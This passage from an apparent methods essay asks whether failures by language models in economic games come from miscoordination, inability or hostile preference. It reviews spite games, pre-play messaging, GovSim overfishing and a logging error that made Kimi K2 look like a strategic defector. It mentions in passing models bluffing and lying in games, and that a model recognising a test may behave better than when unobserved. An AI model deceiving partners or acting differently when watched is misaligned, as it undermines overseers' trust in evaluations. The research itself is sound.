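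The results of the joy-of-destruction game don't establish that people enjoy destroying money. Destruction is free, so any positive s or r, or even mild curiosity, is enough to produce it. Abbink and Sadrieh accept that students may have wanted a higher relative standing, or destroyed money because they expected their partner to. If players were charged as much as the victim loses, only the strongly spiteful would still destroy.

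| Objection | How it could produce harm | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom | Harm is the only interesting thing to do | Real money, and a main task that keeps people busy |
| Experimenter demand | People think the experimenter wants them to use the harmful option | A longer task around the choice, and an equally prominent way to help |
| Confusion | People don't realise what the option does | A quiz on the rules, and a matched version in which the same option helps |
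| Inequality aversion | People pull down whoever has more | Equal sums that both players can see |
| Retaliation | People want to get even for harm they expect | One decision, by one player |

Experiments on deliberate harm also need to control for wording. In the *Sharing game* experiments, people made more competitive choices when the experimenters used words such as "game" and "player". Telling people that the recipient was a computer made no difference. A computer has no use for money, so a wish to make somebody suffer is unlikely to explain the competitive choices.

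### Tests on language models

Few researchers have run these games on language models. The closest version comes from Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, who had eight models, all now old, divide points between themselves and a peer. One set of options was:

| Option | Model's points | Peer's points | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| **2** | 4 | 2 | 2 |
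| **3** | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| **4** | −3 | −5 | 2 |

A selfish model takes option 1. A model that aims to be ahead takes option 2 if r is above 1/4, and never takes option 3 or 4, because they give the same lead as option 2 for fewer points. A spiteful model takes option 2 if s is between 1/5 and 1, and option 4 if s is above 1. Option 3 is never the single best choice for any of these models.

In one transcript, Qwen 3 30B started with option 1, then switched to option 3 after learning that its peer had made an aggressive choice. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call this spite, but a model spiteful enough to prefer option 3 to option 2 should prefer option 4 to both. Measured punishment for the peer's choice, or simply poor reasoning, explains the switch at least as well.

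Several models chose option 2 every time. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe this as cooperative in Mistral Small, whose explanations cited fairness, and as a form of competition in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose explanations gave ethical reasons but also mentioned its advantage over the peer. The choice alone doesn't show whether a model is cooperating or competing, since a model that acts only to avoid being behind would make it too. The prompts also described an evaluation and stated whether each model was leading or lagging, which may have suggested that it was supposed to compete.

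*The Pain Axis* (2026) includes choices closer to the joy-of-destruction game. When a model could either do nothing or delete a user's photos, it deleted them 0% of the time. It also deleted another model's weights (the numbers that make it work) 0% of the time. When researchers steered the model by pushing its internal activity in a direction associated with pain, it deleted the photos 75% of the time and the other model's weights 58% of the time. But it also deleted its own weights 75% of the time, so the steering seems to have made it destructive in general rather than hostile to others. Pushing in random directions also made it more destructive, but to a lesser degree.

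Questionnaires about preferences are less reliable. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave eight models a standard test in which people choose between ways of dividing money. The score is an angle,

arctan[(average for the other − 50) / (average for oneself − 50)],

and anything below about −12° counts as competitive. Somebody who takes 90 on average and leaves the other 38 scores about −17°. All the models' average scores lay between about 8° and 37°, so none was competitive on average. However, reversing the order of the options changed the scores, and GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when asked to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. The scores also failed to predict how the models played a separate game. Three of the eight passed a quiz on that game's rules less than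 23% of the time.

Other experiments test punishment. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), a model gives 50 points to a partner who gives nothing back, and can then pay 6 points to remove 30 of the partner's. A spiteful model would also pay, so separating punishment from spite requires a comparison in which the partner had been generous. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) controls for wording. Models can pay 1 token to remove 3 from a group member, and this option is described in four ways, including "punishment" and "deduction", with the same payoffs. In one example, the model has put 10 tokens into a shared pot and the others have put in 14, 8 and 11. The model could be punishing a member for giving too little if it takes tokens from the one who gave 8, but not if it takes them from the one who gave 14.

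A sound test of hostile preference would combine these controls. Suppose a model and another agent have 10 points each. The model makes one decision, has no information about the other agent's past, and will not meet it again. Option A changes nothing. Under option B, the model loses 1 point and the other agent loses 3. In a matched version, the model still loses 1 point under option B, but the other agent gains 3.

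| What drives the choice | When B takes 3 | When B gives 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spite or a wish to be ahead | B | A |
| Self-interest | A | A |
| Generosity | A | B |
| Confusion, or a habit of choosing B | B | B |

The researchers should use neutral labels and reverse the order of the options in half of the runs. If a model still chooses to harm, it should then have to give up 3 of its own points to destroy 3 of the other agent's, which it would do only out of strong spite. The researchers should also vary whether the other agent can find out who did the harm. The Dutch students destroyed money over four times as often when they could hide it, and a model that recognises a test may likewise behave better than it would unobserved.

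## Pre-play communication as a test of the cause

Testing for hostile preference usually means building a special game. Another test keeps the game that went wrong and lets the players send each other messages before they choose. Such messages are *cheap talk* if they cost nothing and bind nobody. They leave the payoffs alone, so their effect should show whether the players failed for lack of information. The argument has three premises:

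1. If players failed because they didn't know what the other would do, announcing their choices will prevent the failure.
2. If they failed because their interests are opposed, announcing their choices will make no difference.
3. Messages change only what the players expect of each other.

A failure was therefore miscoordination if talking before play fixes it, and conflict if it doesn't. Most failures are harder to classify, but this test works well in the simplest games. In the corridor game, a person who hears "left" has every reason to believe it and go left too. In the prisoner's dilemma, an announcement gives neither player a reason to stop defecting.

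### What talk should do under each cause

Suppose only Ann can speak in the Battle of the Sexes, and she says "Bach". If Ben believes her, he goes to Bach, because 7 points are better than none. The mismatch rate then falls from 52% to zero, although the two still disagree about which concert is better. So if talk fixes a failure, both players must have preferred a match to a mismatch, but they may not have had the same interests.

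If Ben wants Ann to lose, he will use her announcement to avoid her, and they will mismatch every time. One-way talk can thus distinguish friends from enemies who had the same 52% mismatch rate, at least until Ann learns to keep quiet. But Ben may also stay away because he thinks her choice is unfair, so a refusal to follow does not prove hostility.

When both players speak at once, their announcements can clash. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) modelled this for firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. In *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, Crawford (1998) explains the model using the Battle of the Sexes. The players go to the first concert they both announce at the same time. If their announcements never match, they randomise as they would have without talking.

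With one round of talk, let q be the probability that each player announces their own favourite. A clash leaves each with about 4.1 points on average. The players are willing to randomise their announcements only if

10(1 − q) + 4.1q = 7q + 4.1(1 − q),

so q is about 0.67. Their announcements agree 44% of the time, and the total mismatch rate falls to 29%. Repeating the calculation for more rounds gives these mismatch rates:

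| Rounds of two-way talk | Corridor game | Battle of the Sexes |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 50% | 52% |
| **One** | 25% | 29% |
| **Three** | 6% | 18% |
| **Unlimited** | 0% | 18% |

With no talk or only one round of it, players fail to coordinate at almost the same rate in the two games. With more rounds, failures disappear in the corridor game but level off in the Battle of the Sexes, because players hold out for their favourite when they expect another chance to agree. If the less preferred concert is worth 10 − d, the mismatch rate levels off at d/(20 − d), which is low when the conflict of interest is small and rises as it grows.

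Talk has a different effect when fear is what prevents cooperation. If only Ann says "stag", she reassures Ben, but she still has to hope that he believed her. If both say "stag", each has heard the other's plan. Two-way talk should therefore help more than one-way talk in a stag hunt, whereas in the Battle of the Sexes it should help less than one-way talk.

| Cause | One-way talk | Two-way talk |
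|---|---|---|
| No shared convention | Failure ends | Failures fall with each round |
| Different favourites | Failure ends, and the speaker gets their favourite | Failures fall, then level off |
| Fear of the other player | Failures fall if the listener believes the speaker | Failures fall further |
| A gain from defecting whatever the other does | No change | No change |
| Hostile preference | No change, or more failures if the hostile player listens | No change, or more failures |
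| Capability failure | No change, unless the message contains the missing idea | No change, unless a message contains the missing idea |

Communication before play may not help players who are unable to cooperate or players who are unwilling to. If players still fail to cooperate after communicating, the cause could therefore be either incompetence or conflict.

### When a message is worth believing

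All of this depends on whether the listener should believe the speaker. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) give the example of a company that doesn't know how able a new employee is. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her ability, the company can believe her when she says how able she is. If she wants the more demanding job whatever her ability, she will claim high ability regardless, so the claim is worthless, much like a state's claim about its own strength.

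*When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, by Ellingsen and Östling, compares games by whether messages about intentions pass two tests. A message is *self-committing* if a speaker who is believed does best by acting on it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants it to be believed only when it is true.

Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that "stag" can pass the first test and fail the second. In his version of the stag hunt, two stag hunters get 9 each and two hare hunters get 7 each. If one hunts the stag and the other hunts hares, the stag hunter gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 8. Even if Ann plans to hunt hares, she wants Ben to hunt the stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She will therefore say "stag" whatever she plans to do, so Ben learns nothing from it.

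| Message | Would a believed speaker keep to it? | Would a speaker who plans otherwise want to be believed? |
|---|---|---|
| "Left" in the corridor game | Yes | No |
| "Stag" in Aumann's or Affonso's stag hunt | Yes | Yes |
| "Stag" when hares pay the same whatever the partner does | Yes | Doesn't matter to them |
| "Straight" in chicken | Yes | Yes |
| "Cooperate" in the prisoner's dilemma | No | Yes |

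Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would still help. If Ann expects Ben to believe her, hunting the stag is her best choice, so she has no reason to lie. Farrell had suggested that Aumann's objection is compelling if Ann chooses her action before her message, but less clearly so if she speaks before deciding.

Even friendly players can fail to benefit from talking. If Ben ignores everything Ann says, she may as well talk at random, and if she talks at random, he is right to ignore her. Farrell and Rabin call this a *babbling equilibrium* and consider it absurd between people who share a language. It is less far-fetched between two programs that have never worked together.

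### Experiments with people

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) found in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* that players coordinated most often when only one of them could send a message. According to Ellingsen and Östling, players coordinated 48% of the time without messages, 95% with one-way messages and 55% with one round of two-way messages. Three rounds of two-way messages worked better than one. A researcher who tested only a single two-way exchange might have concluded that talk barely helps and that the players were in conflict, when one-way messages might have suggested that they merely lacked information. Some of the difference may have arisen because 27% of players chose to stay silent in the two-way version, compared with 5% in the one-way version.

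One-way talk also has an advantage over two-way talk when players have private information. In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025) had people report their preferences before playing a Battle of the Sexes. About 80% of reports were truthful whether one or both players spoke, but players earned more when only one did.

Stag hunts give less consistent results. The best-known experiment is the choice between a fixed safe payoff and a risky higher one that Cooper and colleagues tested in 1992. Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001) repeated that game and added one with Aumann's problem, and Burton, Loomes and Sefton (2005) compared one-way and two-way talk using different payoffs. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's objection with students in Barcelona. These are the shares of plays in which both players chose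 the risky option:

| Experiment | No talk | One-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooper and colleagues** | 0% | 53% | 91% |
| **Clark, Kay and Sefton, same game** | 2% | Not tested | 70% |
| **Clark, Kay and Sefton, Aumann's problem** | Not reported here | Not tested | 19% |
| **Burton, Loomes and Sefton** | Not reported here | 52% | 34% |
| **Charness, Aumann's problem** | 16% | 86% | Not tested |

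Clark, Kay and Sefton's results seem to support Aumann. In a 1997 version of their paper, when players could gain by lying, they announced the risky option 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time. When both players had announced it, they chose it 50% of the time, compared with 96% in the game where liars gained nothing. However, the game where players could gain by lying was also riskier. A player had to be 87.5% sure that the other would choose the risky option for it to be worth choosing, compared with 80% in the other game.

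Charness's results suggest that neither risk nor the temptation to lie is enough to make talk fail. Each player had to be between 67% and 87.5% sure that the other would cooperate, depending on the version of the game, and one-way talk worked about equally well in every version. With Clark, Kay and Sefton's payoffs, Charness got the better outcome in 84% of plays. But Charness's experiment, run in Barcelona, differed from theirs in that only one player spoke at a time, the messages were on paper, and the participants were different people. Any of these differences could explain why talk worked better there.

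Both players hunted the stag much less often when speakers chose their action before writing their message. Speakers still said "stag" 82% of the time, but both players hunted it in only 38% of plays. Of six separate groups, two nearly always hunted the stag, two soon hunted hares nearly always, and two remained mixed. The drop fits Farrell's suggestion, although the payoffs were the same in either order.

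Burton, Loomes and Sefton also asked some people for their complete plans. By far the most common plan was to say "stag", hunt the stag if the partner also said "stag", and otherwise hunt hares. This is good evidence of fear, because a competitive player would have no reason to hunt the stag after hearing "stag", and a player who always trusted the partner would hunt it whatever the partner said.

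### Experiments with language models

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) reports the largest effect of talk on language models. The models played the four-player stag hunt mentioned earlier, in which each had to be about 67% sure of every partner to risk hunting the stag. In groups of four different models, none hunted the stag without messages. When each could first broadcast a single word, the cooperation rate rose to 96.7%. In groups made up of two pairs of related models, the rate rose from 52.2% to 100%.

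Uncertainty about what the others will do is a natural explanation. A hare hunter gets the same payoff whatever the others do and so has nothing to gain by saying "stag", which means Aumann's objection doesn't apply. The most effective word was "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Vaguer words such as "together" worked less well, as we would expect if uncertainty was preventing cooperation.

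But the prompts also changed. The prompt for choosing a word gave each model the goal of sending a message that would help it coordinate with the others. The later prompt for choosing an action included a question about whether the others' words signalled an intent to cooperate. Models without messages received neither hint. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the instructions, and repeating the test with the same instructions but the words hidden would help to measure this.

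The wording of the prompts may also explain why El Mir and colleagues' models gave up on the stag only when told that some messages were hidden. When the models could see only their neighbours' messages, groups succeeded in 5% of rounds with the warning and in every round without it. The warning came with a leading question: "Consider what unseen players might have said. Is it safe to cooperate?" Even when every message was visible, groups succeeded in 70% of rounds if the prompt mentioned visibility and 100% if it didn't. The prompts without a warning also left out the number of players, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing that messages are missing.

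An agent can also fear that others won't cooperate even after they send apparently clear messages. In one set of trials, GPT-4o hunted hares in the first round 8 times out of 13, before any other player had failed to cooperate. In one of these cases the others had all signalled "stag", but GPT-4o reasoned that differences in capitalisation might mean they were unsure. A researcher who took failed communication as proof of conflict would mistake this choice for deliberate conflict.

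Two-way talk also gave mixed results in the Battle of the Sexes. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, used Affonso's payoffs and let two agents exchange messages before each choice. Over ten rounds without messages, GPT-4o agents went from almost complete mismatch to moderate coordination. With messages, they improved only slightly and did worse overall. Llama 4 Maverick agents improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them.

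Llama 4 Maverick's results with pre-play messages are not good evidence that the agents were in conflict. The model did as well or better with messages when the game was in Vietnamese, but often did slightly worse with them in English and Arabic. The payoffs were the same in all three languages, so incentives alone can't explain the difference. Each version of the game was also run only ten times, so the uncertainty was large.

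### A steadier model without a better-informed one

Lorè and colleagues provide the clearest warning that messages can change behaviour without resolving doubt about a partner. When copies of their small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, exchanged one sentence before each round, the high rate of switching between actions described earlier fell from 63.8% to 18.9%. The fall appeared in all four games:

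| Game | Fall in switching |
|---|---|
| **Snowdrift (a form of chicken)** | 51.6 percentage points |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 45.8 |
| **Harmony** | 43.5 |
| **Stag hunt** | 38.7 |

In Harmony, one action yields 5 if the partner also chooses it and 3 if not, and the other yields 1 or 0. A player should therefore choose the first action every time, however unsure they are about the partner. This means uncertainty about the partner can't explain why models switched so much in Harmony, or why messages reduced the switching. If talk worked mainly by reassurance, we would also expect it to have the largest effect in the stag hunt, but its effect there was the smallest.

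How often players switch actions measures their persistence, but not whether their actions match. If one player always hunts the stag and the other always hunts hares, neither ever switches, but they fail to coordinate in every round. If both switch together every round, they have the worst possible score for persistence but always match. Talk also increased the share of rounds in which both players chose the mutually cooperative action, by 26 to 30 percentage points depending on the game. The share rose even in the prisoner's dilemma, where talk should have made no difference to self-interested players.

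Individual models also varied widely around these averages. Switching fell by 83.2 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and 73.5 for Granite 3.3 8B, but only 14.5 for Gemma 2 9B and 8.3 for Falcon 3 7B. Falcon's switching in the stag hunt barely changed, from 25.1% to 24.6%.

To test how the messages affected play, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and changed only the latest message. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message. Unrelated text reduced it by 7.4 points, more than half as much. But when the researchers presented the unrelated text as the partner's message, expected switching rose by 8.2 points. Qwen's switching therefore depended both on the presence of extra text and on what was presented as the partner's message.

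The other models gave different results. For Falcon, unrelated text worked as well as a real message. For Granite, the latest message had no clear benefit, even though talk greatly reduced its switching over whole games. Its steadier play probably came from earlier messages, its own statements or the history they created. We don't know whether larger models respond the same way.

### Promises, threats and lies

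Besides announcing a choice, a player can use messages to promise, threaten, lie or propose a truce. Any of these other uses can make the effect of talk an unreliable sign of whether miscoordination or deliberate conflict caused the failure.

Suppose a player feels bad about breaking a promise, which lowers their payoff by h points. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting after promising to cooperate then yields 5 − h instead of 5 against a cooperator, and 1 − h instead of 1 against a defector. If h is above 2, a player who has promised to cooperate does best by cooperating, whatever the other does. Talk has ended the failure by changing the players' motives, so its success would wrongly suggest that they had only miscoordinated.

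To test whether promises explained the Barcelona results, Charness had people play a prisoner's dilemma with the same written messages. Speakers promised to cooperate 71 times and kept 7 of those promises. Both players cooperated in only 2 of 90 plays. A strong dislike of breaking written promises is therefore a poor explanation of why talk worked in the stag hunts. A weak preference for honesty could still matter there, because a player loses nothing by keeping a promise to hunt the stag if the other player believes it.

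Promises may matter more in other settings. Charness cites a 1988 experiment by Isaac and Walker in which talk was very effective at getting people to contribute to a common fund, even though each person would have earned more by keeping their money.

Madmoun and Lahlou's models also contributed more after talking, but ended up worse off. In each round, four players could each put up to 20 tokens into a fund that returned only 0.4 tokens to the giver for each token contributed. Players could then pay to punish each other. Single-word messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of what the players had, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. By a rough calculation over ten rounds, losses from punishment rose from about 73 tokens per player to about 158. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that models which signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Whether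 talk reduced the conflict therefore depends on whether conflict is measured by contributions or by punishment.

Threats create another problem. In chicken, a driver who says "straight" may mean it or may be bluffing to make the other swerve. If both drivers make this threat and believe each other, they both swerve and avoid a crash. If neither believes the other, the threats make them no safer. Talk can therefore succeed or fail in the same game, with the same motives, depending on how much the drivers believe each other.

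Liars can make willing partners look uncooperative. El Mir and colleagues replaced one of the four stag hunters with a program that always said "stag" but hunted hares. Success required all four players to hunt the stag, so no group could succeed. Of the other players' choices, 98% were to hunt the stag in the first round, but only 43% were in the second. An observer who recorded only group outcomes would see that talk never led to success, but would miss that nearly all the other players were willing to cooperate until they were deceived.

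Talk can even create a failure that would not have happened without it. Ellingsen and Östling describe this game:

| | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|
| **W** | 3, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **X** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

The row player always does better with W, so a column player who realizes this chooses Y and gets 2. If the row player says "X", a column player who believes it chooses Z. The row player then chooses W, gaining a point and leaving the column player with nothing. A selfish row player would tell this lie without any wish to hurt the column player.

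### Controls for the message test

Several comparisons can narrow down why a message worked:

| Control | Explanation it tests | Result expected from miscoordination |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text in the same place and format | Any extra text makes the agent steadier | Only relevant messages help |
| One-way talk, with each player speaking in turn across runs | Two-way talk failed because announcements clashed | The failure ends whoever speaks |
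| A game in which the agent's own best action never changes | Messages affect behaviour without reducing doubt about the partner | Messages make no difference in that game |
| A choice fixed in advance and truthfully reported by the experimenter | Talk worked through promises, or failed because of lies | The listener responds with the matching choice |

In the game with a fixed best action, the player whose behaviour we are studying must be the one who has that action. Ellingsen and Östling give an example in which the column player always does better with H, while the row player must choose between a safe 10 and an option that yields 11 if the column player chooses H and nothing otherwise. The row player may still doubt that the column player understands the game, so hearing "H" could be reassuring. Harmony avoids this problem because neither player needs to know what the other will do.

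Reporting a choice that is already fixed also changes the game, because the players no longer choose at the same time. The speaker can no longer lie about the choice, and the listener no longer doubts it.

In Madmoun and Lahlou's four-player game, a researcher could keep the instructions the same but replace the models' words with unrelated ones. If cooperation stayed near zero, then extra text and encouragement to coordinate probably didn't cause the original rise to 96.7%.

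## Capability failures mistaken for conflict

An agent that keeps blocking its partner, even after a clear exchange of messages, may want the partner to lose, or it may just be bad at the game. Inability can pass for hostility in at least five ways:

| What goes wrong | What an observer may see |
|---|---|
| The agent misreads the rules | It blocks a partner when both would gain from matching |
| It gets the arithmetic wrong | It takes more than its share of a common resource |
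| It predicts the other player correctly but doesn't use the prediction | It insists on its own favourite |
| It loses track of earlier events | It goes back on a concession |
| The experimenter's software records a move that the agent never made | It betrays a cooperative partner |

Andric's negotiators almost never agreed until they kept notes, so they probably failed because they lost context. The other kinds of inability can be harder to spot because the agent's moves look purposeful.

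### GPT-4 and the alternating partner

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten-round games against other models and simple programs. In the Battle of the Sexes, with the usual payoffs of 10 and 7, one program alternated between the two options, as people often do, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its favourite every time, so the players matched in only five rounds. The paper describes the models' play in these games as "selfish and uncoordinated".

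Selfishness is a poor explanation for this result. GPT-4 earned 50 points, but it would have earned 5 × 10 + 5 × 7 = 85 by following its partner. A selfish player might hold out for a few rounds in the hope that the partner gives in, since ten matches at its favourite would be worth 100. But that can't explain the tenth round, when GPT-4 had no future choices to influence and got nothing instead of 7.

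GPT-4 had not misread its own payoffs either. It behaved the same way when the researchers changed the options' letters and order, and the currency. When they gradually changed the payoffs until the other option became its preferred one, GPT-4 switched to choosing that option every time.

The researchers then asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move. It predicted the alternation correctly from round five when it was playing, and from round three when it was shown the same game as an outside observer. It could therefore recognise the pattern, at least when asked for a prediction.

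Akata and colleagues also told GPT-4 to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. It began to alternate in round five, and matches rose from 50% to 80% of rounds, which would raise its score from 50 to 71. The new prompt added no facts about the partner and didn't ask GPT-4 to be kinder, so GPT-4 probably failed at first largely because it didn't use a prediction it was able to make. However, the prompt may have helped partly by letting the model reason before it answered. In an earlier version, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), the models had to answer with a single token, which is a word or part of a word.

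The change also helped human partners. In an experiment with 195 people, those who played against the version that predicted first matched it more often and earned more in the Battle of the Sexes. They were also more likely to think they had played against a person.

GPT-4's play in the prisoner's dilemma is better described as selfish. After its partner defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. When told in advance that the partner would defect only once, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earned it the most points. Better information made it less cooperative, as we would expect of a self-interested player that understands the game.

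Later models have done better, though unevenly. In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents based on the same model play the Battle of the Sexes with the same payoffs. By round ten, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly, while Llama 3.1 405B still mostly mismatched. These results are averages that include agents instructed to have a selfish personality, and coordination fell sharply when agents had one. Some of the mismatches may therefore reflect an assigned motive rather than a lack of skill.

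Affonso's coordination scores for 25 newer models don't show whether those models still have GPT-4's problem, because the scores include matching pennies. In that game one player wins by matching and the other by not matching, so two skilled players would match only half the time.

### Overfishing in GovSim

GovSim, by Piatti and colleagues (2024), tests whether language models can share a resource without destroying it. In the fishing version, five agents share a lake for up to twelve months. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double, up to that limit. Across this game and two similar ones, the best model preserved the resource in only about 54% of runs.

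A small mistake can empty the lake. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, and each agent catches 120 tons over the year. If each takes 12 tons instead, the stock grows back to only 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second. The agents catch all the remaining fish in the third month, and each ends up with a total of only 32 tons.

A greedy agent doesn't do well here either. Suppose one agent takes 12 tons a month while the other four continue to take 10. The lake is empty in the fifth month, and the greedy agent ends up with about 57 tons instead of 120. An agent that wanted as many fish as possible and could plan ahead would hold back until near the end. An early collapse is therefore better evidence of poor planning than of greed, unless the agents expected each other to overfish and so had a reason to take what they could while the fish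 lasted.

Piatti and colleagues tested the component skills separately by checking whether models understood the rules, whether they chose a sustainable catch when no group was involved, and whether they could calculate the largest sustainable catch. The calculation sometimes required models to estimate for themselves how much the others would take. Models that scored better on these tests tended to sustain the resource longer. This is consistent with a lack of skill causing the failures, but stronger models also differ from weaker ones in other ways, including how their developers trained them to treat people.

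When the researchers also had agents consider what would happen if everybody took more than the sustainable amount, the resource lasted significantly longer. This supplied a missing calculation, but it also encouraged the agents to think about the group. Giving them only the sustainable total would be a cleaner test of whether arithmetic was the problem. The results suggest that poor planning caused many of the collapses, but they don't show what share was due to greed.

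### An empty reply recorded as betrayal

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, checked their own earlier results against the raw transcripts of 1,855 games. They found that a model they had described as a clever defector had mostly not answered at all. The error happened in five steps:

1. The experiment limited each reply to 1,024 tokens. Kimi K2, a model that reasons at length before it answers, often spent them all on hidden reasoning and returned an empty reply.
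2. In the prisoner's dilemma, the program that read the replies treated an empty one as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves.
3. The game records did not distinguish these defections from real choices.
4. The other models mostly cooperated, so they lost to Kimi K2, which got a high rating.
5. The first version of the paper credited Kimi K2 with "strategic defection timing".

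Empty replies looked quite different in other games. In a bluffing game, the software replaced an empty reply with a claim that could never be a bluff, so Kimi K2 appeared honest. In an auction, it entered the bid that theory recommends, so Kimi K2 appeared perfectly rational. In a game where two players try to say the same word, 35.7% of all recorded moves were fragments that the software had extracted from cut-off replies. An observer could easily have mistaken the resulting mismatches for miscoordination.

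The false moves also affected the other players' scores, so deleting them isn't enough to repair the results. In the bluffing game, easy wins against models that weren't answering raised the other players' ratings by 43 to 176 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, the false defections lowered the other players' ratings by 116 to 144 points. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had to recalculate the ratings using only valid games.

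Another error appeared in the first version of the paper even though the models' replies were sound. The researchers had tested whether rewording the bluffing game changed how two models played, and they reported that bluffing disappeared under both new wordings. But the logs of the reworded runs lacked the game history in the field that the analysis program read, so the program found no moves and reported a bluffing rate of zero instead of missing data.

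The corrected figures show how often each model bluffed when it held a low number:

| Model | Original wording | Formal wording | Minimal wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 59% | 59% | 58% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 8% | 67% | 65% |

Rewording had no clear effect on one model and greatly increased bluffing by the other, the opposite of what the first version had reported. All but one of the 1,200 recorded moves matched the models' replies, so checking the replies alone would not have caught this error.

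### Tribes at the bar

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) describes language models as forming controlling "tribes" when they compete for a limited resource. In each round, three or four agents separately decided whether to request one unit of the resource. An agent gained a point if it requested a unit and total demand stayed within capacity, or if it didn't and demand exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point.

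The tribes are statistical categories. Mori and Johnson measured the behaviour of 154 agents across 43 runs and used a clustering program to sort them into three types, which they named Aggressive, Conservative and Opportunistic. Most members of a "tribe" were therefore never in the same run. The agents could not communicate or identify one another, so they could not favour their own group or attack another. Their instructions also explain some of the sorting. Of the agents told to be optimistic, 73% ended up in the Opportunistic group, which made the most requests, while 58% of those told to be cautious ended up in the Conservative group.

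The agents often overloaded the system. With four agents and two units, larger models exceeded capacity in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents that each tossed a coin would exceed it in only 31.25%. But the agents' instructions were to maximise their own score, and a self-interested player wouldn't do that by tossing a coin.

Suppose each of the other three agents makes a request with probability p. Requesting a unit wins if at most one of them does the same, and staying away wins if all three do. The two choices are equally good when

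(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³,

which gives p ≈ 0.65. If all four agents make requests with this probability, no agent can do better by changing its own behaviour, and together they overload the system in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models were slightly below this level. Their overloads need no explanation beyond the scoring rule, let alone hostility.

With three agents and one unit, the scoring rule is even less suited to measuring cooperation. If one agent requests the unit, it wins and the other two lose. If two agents do, they overload the system and lose, while the agent that stayed away wins. The total score is the same in both cases. Mori and Johnson calculate that agents who choose independently get the most wins by requesting half the time, which overloads the system in 50% of rounds.

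The larger models' 72.5% needs further explanation. Mori and Johnson suggest that agents with similar reasoning see the same pattern in recent rounds and rush in together. This would be the same kind of miscoordination that copies of one model show when they need to choose different things. But Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs with larger and smaller models may also have differed in the agents' personalities and in how the experimenters added randomness.

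Personality alone can have a large effect on how often agents overload a system. In runs with three agents and one unit, three optimists overloaded the system in 89% of rounds and three cautious agents in 25%. The optimists' choices were almost uncorrelated, so they weren't acting as a group. Independent requests can produce a rate this high, since three agents that each make a request in 80% of rounds would cause an overload about 90% of the time.

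The Opportunistic agents also did badly for themselves. They made requests in about 85% of rounds but rarely got a unit, and they would have earned a point by staying away whenever the others overloaded the system without them. This looks more like a failure to learn than successful greed. In some runs, the software reversed 15% of the agents' decisions at random, so the records include requests that no agent chose. Self-interest, the assigned personalities and mismatched choices are enough to explain these data.

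### Controls for inability

Researchers can test for inability in several ways, but each test has a weakness:

| Control | Result that suggests inability | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension questions | The agent gives wrong answers about the rules or payoffs | An agent may know the rules and fail to use them |
| Computed best play | The agent's choices cost it points as well as its partner | Spite can also cost the agent points |
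| Scripted partner | The agent fails to adapt to a predictable partner | The agent may be trying to make the partner give in |
| Relabelled options | The agent's choices follow a label or position | The new labels may carry meanings of their own |
| Raw-log check | A recorded move doesn't match the agent's reply | The analysis may still be wrong |
| Common-interest version | The agent still fails when both players get the same payoff | The new game may be easier |

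Comprehension questions should test whether the agent can work out what to do, as well as whether it knows the rules. A GovSim agent may know that fish double each month and still be unable to work out how many it can safely catch. The experimenter's explanation also needs checking. In one of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's games, a message told both players that they would earn a point for an accurate prediction, but the software gave the point only to the player who made the prediction.

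Researchers have to compute best play from the game that the agents actually faced. The first version of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's paper compared bluffing rates with a target of 34%, which came from payoffs that the software didn't use. With the real payoffs, Pechon-Elkins and Chun found an equilibrium in which players bluff two-thirds of the time when they hold a low number. A model that played this equilibrium would have looked far too deceptive against the old target.

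A scripted partner removes doubt about what the other side will do, and scripting only the requests or only the replies can help locate where an exchange goes wrong. Scripts are most informative when the agent can do better by adapting to them, as GPT-4 could. Against a program that always gave in, GPT-4's best play would have been to choose its favourite every time, and nobody would have noticed its failure to adapt.

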